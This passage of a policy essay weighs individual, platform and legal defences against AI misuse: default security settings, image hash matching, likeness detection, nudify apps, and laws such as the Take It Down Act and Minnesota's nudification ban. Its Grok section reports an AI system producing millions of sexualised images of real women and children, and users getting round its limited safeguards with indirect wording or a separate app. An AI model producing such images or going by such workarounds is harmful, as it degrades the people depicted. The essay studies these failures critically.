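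Blocking at this scale gives one company a great deal of power. Cloudflare decides which crawlers count as verified, which companies may mix search and training, and what the default is for new customers. Weiss and colleagues report that nearly 80% of leading AI companies are also Cloudflare customers. Within eleven weeks in 2026, Cloudflare announced one policy for Googlebot and replaced it with another, and millions of site owners could have lost search traffic by misreading the change. In August, Search Engine Journal described a site owner who couldn't work out why their Cloudflare dashboard listed Googlebot and Bingbot as blocked. A small business that leaves these decisions to an intermediary doesn't have to track crawlers itself, but it has to live with the intermediary's mistakes and commercial interests.

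### Copies already taken

Blocking, like cloaking and poisoning, does not affect copies that developers already hold. The C4 dataset contains text that Common Crawl gathered in April 2019, more than four years before OpenAI published a crawler name that site owners could block. Longpre and colleagues' figures show how much of that text its owners would now withhold.

Images can be an exception. LAION-5B contains links to pictures and descriptions of them, but not the pictures themselves. A developer who starts with it today has to download each picture from the site that hosts it, and the site can still refuse that request with a network-level block. Spawning, a company that builds tools for creators, designed a file called ai.txt that developers are supposed to read when they download a picture, so an artist can change her mind after someone has added the link to a dataset. Like robots.txt,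 ai.txt depends on developers' cooperation.

An owner's rules also don't cover copies posted on other sites. Suppose the illustrator bars every training crawler from her portfolio, and a client then posts one of her drawings on its own website. The client's robots.txt governs that copy, and if the client wants AI services to recommend its products, it may well allow the crawlers.

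## What changes when platforms protect everyone by default?

A website owner decides which crawlers may copy a site, but a company that serves millions of sites can decide for all of them at once, as Cloudflare has begun to do. Other companies have made similar changes to passwords, private messages and web connections. Some figures from before and after those changes help check the earlier calculation, in which a mediocre default outperformed a better tool that few people chose.

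### Two-step verification at Google

Two-step verification is Google's name for two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login that some online games reward players for using. It matters for impersonation because a fraudster who gets into the illustrator's account can write to her mother under her real name and copy photos she shared only with friends.

Google first offered two-factor authentication for Gmail in 2011. Seven years later, Dark Reading reported that fewer than 10% of active accounts used it (*Less than 10% of Gmail Users Employ Two-Factor Authentication*, 2018). Even after recovering a hijacked account, only 3.1% of users turned it on, according to a paper by Google and University of California researchers cited in Duo's *Two-Step Verification or Two Factor*.

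Google could have required extra security on its accounts, but it worried about losing customers. IAPP's *Research finds more password security is needed* quotes Google engineer Grzegorz Milka asking, "How many people would we drive out of using Google accounts" if the company did so. His team had just found 67 million valid Google passwords on black markets.

In October 2021, Google began turning on two-step verification for people who had not asked for it. Guemmy Kim (2022) reported for Google in *Making you safer with 2SV* that the company had enrolled more than 150 million people and made the setting compulsory for over 2 million YouTube creators. If Google had two billion active accounts, an illustrative figure, seven years of persuasion would have enrolled fewer than 200 million of them. Automatic enrolment added another 150 million in four months.

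Kim also reported a 50% drop in compromised accounts among the enrolled users. That figure is harder to interpret, because Kim doesn't explain how Google calculated it, and Google did not respond when TechTarget asked for more information. Google also chose which accounts to enrol. It said in 2021 that it would start with accounts that already had a backup, such as a recovery phone number, and the owners of those accounts may be attacked more or less often than other users.

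If Google compared the same accounts before and after enrolment, the 50% drop also includes the effect of other changes in those months. Suppose hijackers took over 10 in every 1,000 of these accounts before and 5 after. If Google's other defences would have cut the number to 8 anyway, two-step verification prevented 3 of 8 hijackings, or 38%. If rising attacks would otherwise have increased it to 12, two-step verification prevented 7 of 12, or 58%. Google could have measured the effect of two-step verification by enrolling a random half of the eligible accounts first and comparing the two halves.

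Default protection prevents more hijackings than an opt-in setting, even at the lower figure of 38%. If 10% of people use an opt-in setting that stops half of the hijackings they would otherwise face, it prevents 5% of all hijackings, assuming those users are at average risk. A default that 95% of people keep and that stops 38% prevents 36%. TechTarget found many complaints in Google's help forum about automatic enrolment, and most users can switch the setting off. Google has not published how many did, but 87% would have to do so for the default to prevent as few hijackings as the opt-in setting.

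Thieves probably hijacked few other people's accounts in place of the protected ones, because they use software that tries every stolen password on their lists.

### Encryption, HTTPS and the tracking prompt

WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption to everyone's chats in 2016. In interviews about messaging apps, most participants couldn't tell it from weaker encryption, but those who used WhatsApp had it anyway.

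HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, so that someone on the same Wi-Fi network can't read or alter the page. Setting it up used to take website owners money and effort. In 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, began issuing the necessary certificates for free, and many hosting companies then installed them automatically. In 2018 Google's Chrome browser began labelling sites without HTTPS "Not secure". Visitors to sites that adopted HTTPS were protected without having to do anything.

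Until April 2021, an iPhone app could read a number that identified the phone to advertisers, unless the owner had found a setting to prevent it. Apple then changed the default, and apps now need the owner's permission to read the number.

| Protection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp end-to-end encryption | Some chats only | All chats on up-to-date apps, with about a billion users in 2016 |
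| HTTPS | 58% of page loads worldwide, June 2017 | 81%, February 2020 |
| Apple's tracking prompt | Under a third of users had limited tracking | About seven in eight users had not allowed tracking, May 2021 |

The HTTPS figures are from Let's Encrypt, and the tracking figures are estimates by advertising and analytics firms. The last figure probably overstates how many people refused, because it includes people whose apps had not yet asked. Firms that counted only people who had seen the prompt found agreement rates several times higher. Some companies also adapted to the change. University of Oxford researchers compared 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after it and found about as much tracking software afterwards, and a few apps had another way to recognise the same phone.

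These changes spread quickly partly because they took little effort from users. Encryption in WhatsApp doesn't change how a message looks, but a cloak that a platform applied to every portrait would change how people's faces look, and many people would probably switch it off.

### Optional encryption on Instagram

Meta, which owns both Instagram and WhatsApp, offered end-to-end encryption as an option on Instagram from 2023. It announced in March 2026 that it would withdraw the option, and did so on 8 May. Engadget's *Meta is killing end-to-end encryption in Instagram DMs* quotes a spokesperson's explanation that "very few people were opting in". Meta did not say how many people had opted in, so outsiders cannot check whether low uptake was the whole reason.

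The design of Instagram's encryption option made low uptake almost certain. According to Engadget, it was available only in some areas, and users had to turn it on separately for each chat. Suppose half of users could get it, a tenth of those knew about it, a fifth of those wanted it, and they turned it on in a tenth of their chats. It would then cover only 0.1% of chats, even though a fifth of the people who knew about it wanted it. Sifaoui (2026) makes the same objection in *Built to fail*, calling low adoption an expected result of these conditions. The Global Encryption Coalition (2026), a group of digital rights organisations, asked Meta to make encryption the default on Instagram, as it is doing on Messenger.

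Instagram can now read the photos, videos and voice notes in its users' direct messages, according to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back*. A company can easily withdraw an optional protection that few people use, because few will notice the loss. Withdrawing a default protection affects far more people and would probably cause more protest, but the company can still do it, much as Cloudflare dropped its plan for Googlebot.

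### Matching known images

For intimate images, platforms can check every upload, but victims still have to act first. StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, uses hash matching. *How StopNCII.org Works* describes the steps.

Suppose a woman fears that a former partner will post an intimate photo of her. She selects the photo on the StopNCII website, and software on her phone turns it into a hash, a short string of digits that serves as a fingerprint. Only the hash leaves her phone. She receives a case number and a PIN to follow her case. Participating platforms compare her hash with hashes of the images on their services. They check any match against their rules on intimate image abuse and remove images that break them.

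An ordinary digital fingerprint changes completely if one pixel changes, so an abuser could avoid a match by cropping the photo slightly. Image hashes tolerate small changes better. PDQ, an image hash that Meta published, shrinks the picture, discards its colours and records the remaining pattern of light and dark as 256 ones and zeros. A compressed copy of a photo might differ from the original in 5 of the 256 places, while an unrelated photo differs in about half. Platforms often treat a difference of 31 places or fewer as a match.

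If a woman hashes an AI-made nude of herself, platforms can block copies of it, but an abuser can generate another with a different pose and lighting. The new image's hash may have little in common with the first, so the platforms may not block it. She has to find and hash each new fake, and the abuser can make one in less than a minute.

Sources disagree about whether StopNCII covers AI-made images. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* says it doesn't, but SWGfL recommends StopNCII to platforms that must prevent the sharing of explicit deepfakes. The method works on any image file, including AI-made ones, so the practical limit is that victims need a copy of the image. Many don't have one, because the images circulate in private groups or on sites they never visit.

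Hash matching also works only on platforms that take part. SWGfL counts about 2 million protected images and is asking more platforms to join. Pressure on platforms has grown in Britain, where Ofcom's recommendation to use hash matching for intimate images came into force on 30 September 2026, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services*. It is too early to know the recommendation's effect.

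Checks in a related system rarely find anything. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, keeps hashes of known child sexual abuse images. IWF's *Image Intercept* reports that its tool for smaller companies compared 12.6 million files with the list in 2025 and found 16,339 matches, about one in 770. Each match stopped an image that would otherwise have circulated again. Nobody knows how many new abuse images were among the other files, because a hash list can't recognise them.

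### Looking for a face

To find new fakes, a platform has to search for a person's likeness rather than a particular picture. In October 2025, YouTube opened its likeness detection system to members of its partner programme, which pays creators. Creators show identification and record a short video of their faces. YouTube then compares new uploads with that recording, lists videos that may show an AI-altered version of the face, and lets the creator request their removal.

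This handles newly generated material that hashes miss, but only for people who enrol. A teenager whose classmate has made a fake of her is unlikely to have enrolled beforehand. It also did not search for voices when it was first released, so it would not have helped with a voice clone made from the illustrator's podcast interview.

Meta has tried protecting celebrities by default. In 2024 it began comparing faces in suspicious adverts with the profile pictures of public figures, since fraudsters often use famous faces to sell fake investments. In many countries it enrolled the celebrities automatically and let them opt out. This is fairly easy because there are few celebrities and their faces are already public.

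Extending the same protection to everyone would require a face template for each person, which is what people use cloaks to avoid giving to face search companies. Facebook once had such a collection, but announced in 2021 that it would delete the templates of more than a billion people, citing public concern about face recognition. A platform could store the templates more carefully than Clearview does, but thieves might still steal them and governments might still demand them. Letting each person choose whether to enrol avoids that risk but keeps coverage low, and the people who enrol are likely to be those who already earn money from being seen.

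### Grok's safeguards

A company that runs an image generator can refuse to make fakes of people. It needs no hash or face template to do this, and refusing protects even people who have never heard of the generator. But this protection depends on the company choosing to refuse. The clearest measurements come from Grok, the chatbot owned by the same company as X.

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's public account to undress women and children in photos. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images that Grok posted in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that followed. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the later images showed sexualised women, nearly as many as the total number of images that StopNCII protects.

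The Center for Countering Digital Hate made a second, higher estimate of about 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children, including 23,000 of children. It based the 23,000 on 101 images of children found in a random sample of 20,000, so chance alone could put that figure off by about a fifth in either direction.

X was the least-cost avoider here, because it owned both the generator and the site that published the results. It also had a reason to delay. Its owner, Elon Musk, had set off the surge by posting a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and on 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) had reported a post from Grok's own account about "lapses in safeguards" on 3 January. X first restricted the feature on 8 January,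 by limiting it to paying users. This reduced the number of images, but people who wanted the feature now had to buy a subscription.

About a week later X announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits also didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make such edits in private.

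The study of public Grok conversations described earlier began in February, after all these changes, and found sexualised images of real people in about 3% of conversations that produced an image. This can't be compared directly with the 41% that Conger and colleagues found in January, because the January figure covers any sexualised image of a woman, while the later one covers only requests that a human reviewer had confirmed. Fontana and colleagues had no data from before the restrictions and decline to say whether the rate fell. It probably did, but nobody can now measure by how much.

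Their work also suggests why a safeguard that checks only for explicit words is not enough. The most common request, made in 60% of cases, was for more revealing clothing, and 42% of cases included an explicit request to remove clothing or expose more skin. But users also asked Grok to shorten a hem, make fabric see-through or copy a costume from a second picture, and these edits might be harmless in a fashion shoot. Fontana and colleagues therefore want platforms to examine the source photo, the request and the finished image together before publishing.

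X might have found it easier to look for repeat users than to judge each request. Of 839 people who obtained such images, 170 did so more than once and accounted for 56% of the cases. Nine accounts were responsible for a fifth of the cases. X could suspend those nine quickly, and although their owners could open new accounts, the platform could see the pattern of repeat use, which no single victim can.

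A platform's own reporting system may not get abusive images removed. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers reported intimate images on X as non-consensual nudity, and X removed none of them within three weeks. X quickly removed images that the researchers reported as copyright violations.

### Nudify apps and their adverts

If a mainstream chatbot refuses a request, the user can turn to a dedicated "nudify" app. More than 200 such services exist, according to *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), and they are built on freely available models. Large platforms help people find them. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes an audit in which searches for terms such as "undress app" on Google, Yahoo and Bing all led to a nudify app within the first 20 results. Journalists have also documented thousands of adverts for these apps on Instagram. App stores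 removed dozens of the apps after press coverage, although they had presumably approved them earlier.

Nudify apps also spread by word of mouth, which cloaks lack. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined six Reddit communities devoted to sexual AI images and found 3,683 posts that mentioned a commercial nudify app. In one small community, these made up 41.5% of all posts. Users who discuss the apps often share referral codes, so they benefit when others sign up. In the Bass model, this raises the apps' imitation coefficient, q.

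The best evidence on what happens when a large service disappears comes from MrDeepfakes, the best-known forum for fake sexual videos. It closed in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, when a company it depended on cut it off. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined whether activity then fell on three other sites. They estimated what would have happened otherwise by combining other pornographic categories on each site into a mixture that had closely followed the fake-image category before the closure, and treated any later gap between the two as the effect.

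Activity rose on other sites. One forum received about 737 more posts a week than predicted and gained 111 more new contributors. On 4chan's adult request board, the increase was about 3,294 posts a week, and 86% of a sample of 1,000 original posts there asked for AI or edited sexual images of someone. On the third site, posts labelled AI-generated increased by about 103 a week, while posts labelled as fakes or as showing celebrities did not change significantly. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the law moved activity to other sites rather than reducing it.

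The increase may be too large for migration from MrDeepfakes alone to explain. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or about 134 a week, and the first forum's increase is more than five times that. Improvements in image generators during 2025 could also explain the rise, since they would add to the number of AI fakes without affecting the ordinary categories used for comparison. The first forum had also begun to diverge from those categories in March, before either event. So the study is good evidence that the closure did not cause a general fall, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise, and it can't show how much MrDeepfakes would have grown.

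### What platforms can't reach

Refusals, app bans and account suspensions all depend on a company controlling access to the tool. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, can run on a private computer where no company sees the request. Cui and colleagues found that such models, taken from public hosting sites, play an important part in the trade on 4chan. They also identified 61 active providers who make images for others, some for money and some for recognition, so a requester doesn't need to know how to run a model.

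Hosting sites are one place where a company can still intervene. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that CivitAI, a popular site for sharing image models, changed its rules as legal pressure grew. Removing a model stops new downloads, but people who already have it keep their copies.

Default protections on large platforms probably stop casual abusers more than determined ones. A boy who would type one sentence to a chatbot may not bother to find a forum, wait for a stranger and pay for the result. Someone determined to humiliate a particular woman probably will. Nobody has measured how many abusers belong to each group.

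### Surveillance and wrongful blocking

A platform has to inspect uploads to match them. End-to-end encryption prevents it from inspecting messages, so encrypting them by default protects privacy but blocks the matching that would protect victims. Digital Watch's *Meta removes encrypted messaging from Instagram DMs* reports that critics say encryption makes it harder to detect harm to minors, while the Global Encryption Coalition says journalists and human rights defenders are among those who need it. A phone could check photos before encrypting them. Apple announced such a system for child abuse images in 2021 and abandoned it the following year after critics warned that governments could demand searches for other material.

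Platforms can also remove innocent pictures by mistake. A platform can't tell from a hash whether the original photo was intimate, so a politician could submit the hash of an embarrassing but ordinary picture. To prevent this, StopNCII has the platform look at a matching image before removing it. Finding new images is riskier, because the platform has to rely on software that guesses what a picture shows. Suppose people upload 100 million pictures a day and one in 10,000 is abusive. Software that catches 90% of the abusive pictures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would find 9,000 abusive pictures and flag about 100,000 innocent ones.

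In 2022 The New York Times reported on a father who had photographed his small son's groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photo, and Google closed his account. The police cleared him, but he did not get his e-mail or photos back. Someone who dislikes a self-protection tool like Fawkes can stop using it, but the father could do little except appeal to the company that had made the mistake.

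### AI-assisted attacks and old defences

Central defaults look strongest against hacking. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap open models. But they exploited no new weaknesses, and NCSC officials wrote that good security practice could prevent nearly everything they had seen.

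They were addressing organisations, many of which employ people to install updates and check who has access to what. Households have no such staff, so their security depends largely on whether their phones update automatically and their e-mail providers ask for a second proof of identity. AI also leaves less time to fix weaknesses. In Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the NCSC warns that attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Under those conditions, an update that installs automatically protects a household better than one its owner has to start.

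The NCSC's estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because attacks that defeat good practice are more likely to go unreported or undetected. It also concerns break-ins to computer systems. A stranger can clone the illustrator's voice from a podcast, or ask a chatbot to alter her public photo, without breaking into anything, so an updated phone and a second login step would not stop him.

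## What can law do that individuals and platforms cannot?

A platform can withdraw a protection whenever it no longer suits the business, as Meta did with encrypted chats on Instagram. A state can order companies to protect people, fine those that refuse, and let victims claim compensation. But two laws with the same purpose can protect very different numbers of people, because some laws leave most of the work to victims and others require nothing from them.

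### Removal on request

In May 2025 the US Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026 the FTC has also enforced the Act's notice-and-takedown rule, which requires platforms to remove an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The rule covers websites, apps and online services where users post content, and each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

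Suppose a teenager finds a fake nude of herself that a classmate has posted. She, or someone acting for her, has to send the platform a signed request that identifies the image and says where it is. According to the National Law Review, the request must also include her contact details and a statement that she believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual. If the image is still up after 48 hours, she can report the platform to the FTC, as the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. The Act doesn't let her sue the platform, so the next step is up to the FTC.

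The 48-hour deadline starts only when someone requests removal, but victims may not know the images exist. For more than seven months, Mallory Jones did not know that a man had turned her Instagram photos into AI fakes and posted them on several pornographic sites under her name. Each had hundreds of thousands of views. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) includes her account and cites an estimate that more than half of victims don't know who made the images.

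The rule's effect can shrink at each step from discovery to removal, as some illustrative figures show. Suppose victims find half of the images while people are still viewing them and report 60% of those. Suppose platforms comply with 90% of reports, and 40% of the views would have come after the removal. The rule then averts 36% of the views for a victim who reports (0.9 × 0.4), but only about 11% across all victims (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.36). As with hash matching, a victim also has to start again with each new fake.

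Hundreds of British under-18s who reported sexual images of themselves said that someone had faked or manipulated the images, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*. But such counts include only children who found the image and were willing to tell a stranger about it.

On 20 May 2026, a day after enforcement of the removal rule began, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. The letters said that the companies appeared to have no process for requesting removal, but that this was not a formal finding of a violation. Researchers have counted more than 200 nudify services, so the letters reached only a small part of them. The rule is also a poor fit for these companies because it concerns images that a site publishes. A nudify site could add a removal form and continue making fake nude images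 for customers who save them to their own phones.

No lawsuit under the removal rule appears to have followed the letters so far, and there seem to be no published figures on requests, refusals or complaints. Without such figures, nobody can tell whether images now come down faster or whether abusers post fewer of them. The study that found more activity on three other sites after MrDeepfakes closed can't show the rule's effect, because it covered a period before platforms had to comply.

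### The free-speech objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and other critics argue that the Take It Down Act's removal rule will lead platforms to remove lawful material. The notice and takedown system in American copyright law lets the person who posted the material contest a removal and makes people who send knowingly false notices liable for damages. The Act's rule has neither safeguard, and it shields platforms that remove lawful material in good faith.

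By a rough calculation, platforms have a financial incentive to remove disputed images. If a moderator thinks a disputed request has a 5% chance of being valid, leaving the image up risks an average penalty of about $2,650 (0.05 × $53,088), while removing it loses perhaps a cent of advertising. Even if the FTC pursued only one violation in 1,000, the expected penalty would be $2.65, so removing the image would still be in the platform's financial interest. President Trump gave critics another reason for concern when he told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself too.

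The rule covers only intimate images, and a moderator can usually see whether a picture shows nudity, so it is harder to use against a news article than a copyright notice is. But a moderator can't see whether the person consented, so adult performers and people who post nude photos of themselves are most likely to lose lawful posts to a false report. It is unclear how often this happens or how often the rule helps.

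### One signal for many companies

Victims have less work to do if one request can reach many companies. In 2009, privacy researchers proposed a browser setting called Do Not Track, which would add `DNT: 1` to every request for a web page. The FTC endorsed the idea in 2010, and the major browsers soon offered it. Users had to switch it on only once, but no law required websites to honor it. California required them only to disclose how they responded.

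Advertisers and privacy advocates argued for years about what counted as tracking. When Microsoft turned on the Do Not Track signal by default in Internet Explorer, advertisers refused to honour it, arguing that a default did not express anybody's choice. The standards group working on the signal closed in 2019, and Apple removed the setting from Safari the same year, partly because trackers could use the signal itself to help recognise a browser. Many millions of people may have used the signal, but it had almost no effect.

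Global Privacy Control, which appeared in 2020, works almost identically to Do Not Track, adding the line `Sec-GPC: 1` to web requests, but it has legal backing. California's rules require businesses to treat the signal as a valid request not to sell or share the user's personal data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring such signals, among other things. Colorado, Connecticut, Texas and several other states now also require businesses to honour opt-out signals. Some privacy-focused browsers send the signal automatically, and from January 2027 California will require browser makers to offer a setting that sends an opt-out signal.

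Legal force hasn't produced full compliance. Researchers at Wesleyan University checked thousands of sites between late 2023 and spring 2024 and found that fewer than half of the sites they could assess recorded the user's opt-out correctly. That is still far better than compliance with Do Not Track, and a regulator can fine the sites that don't comply.

Neither signal stops an AI developer from collecting a photo. A browser sends the signal to the sites its user visits, so a crawler copying the illustrator's portfolio never receives it. But Do Not Track's history is still a reasonable guide to robots.txt, because both work only if the companies they are meant to restrain choose to comply.

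### One deletion request to every data broker

Data brokers sell information about people they have no direct dealings with. A fraudster who has cloned the illustrator's voice still needs her mother's name and phone number, which a broker may sell. Until recently, Californians who wanted their data deleted had to write to each of roughly 500 registered brokers, which would take more than 80 hours at ten minutes each. Many requests would also have gone unanswered. When researchers at the University of California, Irvine, asked every registered broker what it held about them, more than 40% did not reply.

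California's Delete Act replaced those requests with one form, which the state opened to the public in January 2026. Since August, brokers have had to collect the list of requests at least every 45 days, delete the data of everyone on it, and keep deleting any data they later acquire about those people. A broker that fails to comply owes $200 per request per day. Ignoring 100,000 requests for one day would cost a broker $20 million.

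More than 100,000 Californians signed up in the first weeks, about 0.3% of the state's adults. That is close to the share of Americans who would have had Fawkes if every download had gone to a different person. Take-up has presumably grown since, but people can't use even a single free form that takes a few minutes unless they know it exists. If 2% of adults used it and brokers complied fully, the other 98% would still be in the brokers' files.

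It is too early to measure how well brokers comply, but an older test gives reason for caution. In 2024 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tried to remove volunteers' details from people-search sites. Requests its staff sent by hand removed about 70% of the listings, and paid removal services removed fewer on average. The new law has stronger penalties, but it exempts some public-record information and doesn't cover what a company collects from its own customers. Nobody has yet shown that deletion reduces fraud. A fraudster needs only one source for a phone number, so removing it from nine brokers out of ten may achieve little.

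### Minnesota's ban on nudification

A ban on making pornographic deepfakes does not require potential victims to do anything. Jessica Guistolise told Minnesota lawmakers in February 2026 that a man she had trusted for more than 20 years had used a family photo from her Facebook account to make pornographic images and videos of her. He had done the same to more than 80 other women. Her account was already private, but he could see the photo because he was a friend. Another of his victims, Molly Kelly, said that she could choose not to post pictures of her children, but "any child on any playground can be turned into a target in seconds".

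Minnesota's law on AI nudification applies to the companies behind the tools. It bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photo did not, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). A company can owe up to $500,000 for each unlawful use, and victims can sue for damages. MPR News also mentions exceptions for cases requiring technical or artistic skill. Lawmakers passed the law by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026).

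xAI, the company that makes Grok, sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. A federal judge, Donovan Frank, twice refused to suspend it. In September he found that xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that it did not fear irreparable harm. He did not decide whether the law was constitutional. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The ban had been in force for two months.

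xAI argues that the law restricts free speech. According to Fortune (2026), the company objects that the law doesn't protect firms that try in good faith to prevent such images, and that it covers images whose subject consented, or even made them herself. It also objects that "intimate part" includes parts of the body that people routinely show in public. Minnesota's definition includes the inner thigh, so an AI picture that put a runner in shorts might count.

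Not all of the company's critics support the law. The technology writer Masnick (2026), who thinks people should shun nudify apps, expects the ban to fail. Masnick compares it with Minnesota's earlier law against sharing real intimate images, which the state's Supreme Court upheld in 2020 because it was narrow. That law applied only to people who intentionally shared an image without consent, and it had seven exemptions, including ones for journalism and medical treatment. The nudification ban applies regardless of intent or consent.

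Minnesota's lawyers reply that xAI is challenging the whole law before anyone has enforced it, so the company has to show that the law's unconstitutional uses outweigh its constitutional ones. They add that any free-speech interest belongs to Grok's users, not xAI.

The dispute about consent is the hardest to resolve. An exception for consensual images would answer much of the objection, but a chatbot can't tell whether the woman in an uploaded photo agreed. If users only had to tick a box, abusers would tick it. If companies had to verify consent, many would find it cheaper to refuse every such request, which is roughly what the current law requires. A law that punished companies only after a complaint would be easier to defend in court, but victims would again have to find and report the images themselves.

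The ban changed a product before anyone had paid a fine. xAI told the court that it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and was moderating over 10% more of their image-editing prompts (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*). xAI had an interest in showing that the law was a burden. Its policy already prohibited users from undressing real people, so some of the extra blocking probably affected milder edits. The restrictions also depended on the user's location, so a man in Wisconsin could still upload a photo of a woman in Minnesota.

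None of this is evidence that fewer Minnesotans became victims. Two months was a short time to see a change, and there is no good count of victims from before the law. Like the platforms' own safeguards, the ban would probably stop casual users more than determined ones, if the courts let it stand.

### Bans in Britain and the EU

Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The police can act even if the abuser never publishes the picture, but they first have to learn that it exists. In December 2025 the British government also announced that it would criminalise supplying nudification tools, so that prosecutors could charge sellers without waiting for a victim.

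On 7 May 2026, EU negotiators agreed on a package of changes to the AI Act, the law that regulates AI systems across member states. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the package includes a ban on nudifier apps that takes effect in December, so it is too new to have had a measurable effect. The Act's earlier ban on building face databases by indiscriminate scraping hasn't closed PimEyes.

### A right over one's own face and voice

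The Take It Down Act wouldn't cover a fake advert in which the illustrator seems to recommend an investment, because the advert isn't intimate. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give everyone a federal right over realistic digital copies of their voice and likeness. The version senators introduced in 2025 would require platforms to remove unauthorised copies after a notice and use digital fingerprints to keep the same file from returning. It would also make companies liable for products designed mainly to produce such copies. The bill has exceptions for news, criticism and parody.

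The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in June 2026. A few senators raised free-speech concerns but thought they could resolve them before a full Senate vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. The bill will not bind any platform unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

Like the Take It Down Act, most of the bill would help only people who find a fake and report it. Unlike a famous singer, the illustrator has no staff to look for imitations. Her mother could not send a notice about a phone call that used a cloned voice, because no platform hosts the call and the scammer is unlikely to keep a copy where anyone can find it.

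### Copyright opt-outs in Europe

EU copyright law makes some opt-outs binding. Under a 2019 directive, anyone may copy works that are lawfully available online to analyse them by computer, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. The reservation should be machine-readable. Research organisations may copy for scientific purposes even if the rights holder objects. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting reservations.

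The form of a notice against copying can affect whether it has legal force. LAION, the group behind the LAION-5B dataset, downloaded a picture by the German photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock photo site whose terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated copying. A Hamburg court rejected his claim in 2024 because LAION was doing research. An appeal court agreed in December 2025 and also held that the notice would not have counted as machine-readable when LAION copied the picture in 2021.

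An artist who uses the right format is better protected than she would be with robots.txt elsewhere, because a developer that ignores the file may be breaking the law. But the law still protects only those who opt out, and many artists have never heard of robots.txt or can't edit the file. Requiring developers to get permission first would protect all of them, but it would also make training much harder for small developers who can't negotiate with millions of owners.

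An artist with a valid reservation may still be unable to tell whether a developer respected it, because she can't inspect the training data. No study has measured whether European opt-outs reduced the amount of protected work that developers copied. In the United States, which has no equivalent rule, authors have obtained money by suing. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was lawful, so the remaining dispute was over how the company got its copies.

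### Clearview AI and the limits of borders

Clearview AI is a good test of whether a state can enforce its rules against a foreign company. Regulators in several European countries ruled that its scraping broke data protection law. Their rulings did not require each person in the database to find her own photo.

| Country | Years | Fines and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
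| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €25.2 million |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

European fines against Clearview total over €100 million. French regulators added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied with their first decision. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb said Clearview had ignored the EU fines and filed a criminal complaint against its managers. Clearview says it has no office or customers in the EU and that EU law does not apply to it. European regulators can't seize assets in the United States without help from an American court.

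A tribunal cancelled Britain's fine against Clearview in 2023 on the ground that the company served only foreign police and security agencies, which were outside British data protection law. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back.

American law was more effective against Clearview. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires businesses to get consent before collecting a person's face data, and it lets individuals sue. In 2022, to settle a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide. It also agreed not to serve Illinois police or other state agencies for five years. A separate class action was settled in 2025. Because Clearview could not pay large damages, the people in the database are to receive a share in the company, worth about $52 million at the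 time. Several state attorneys general objected that the victims would profit from the company's growth.

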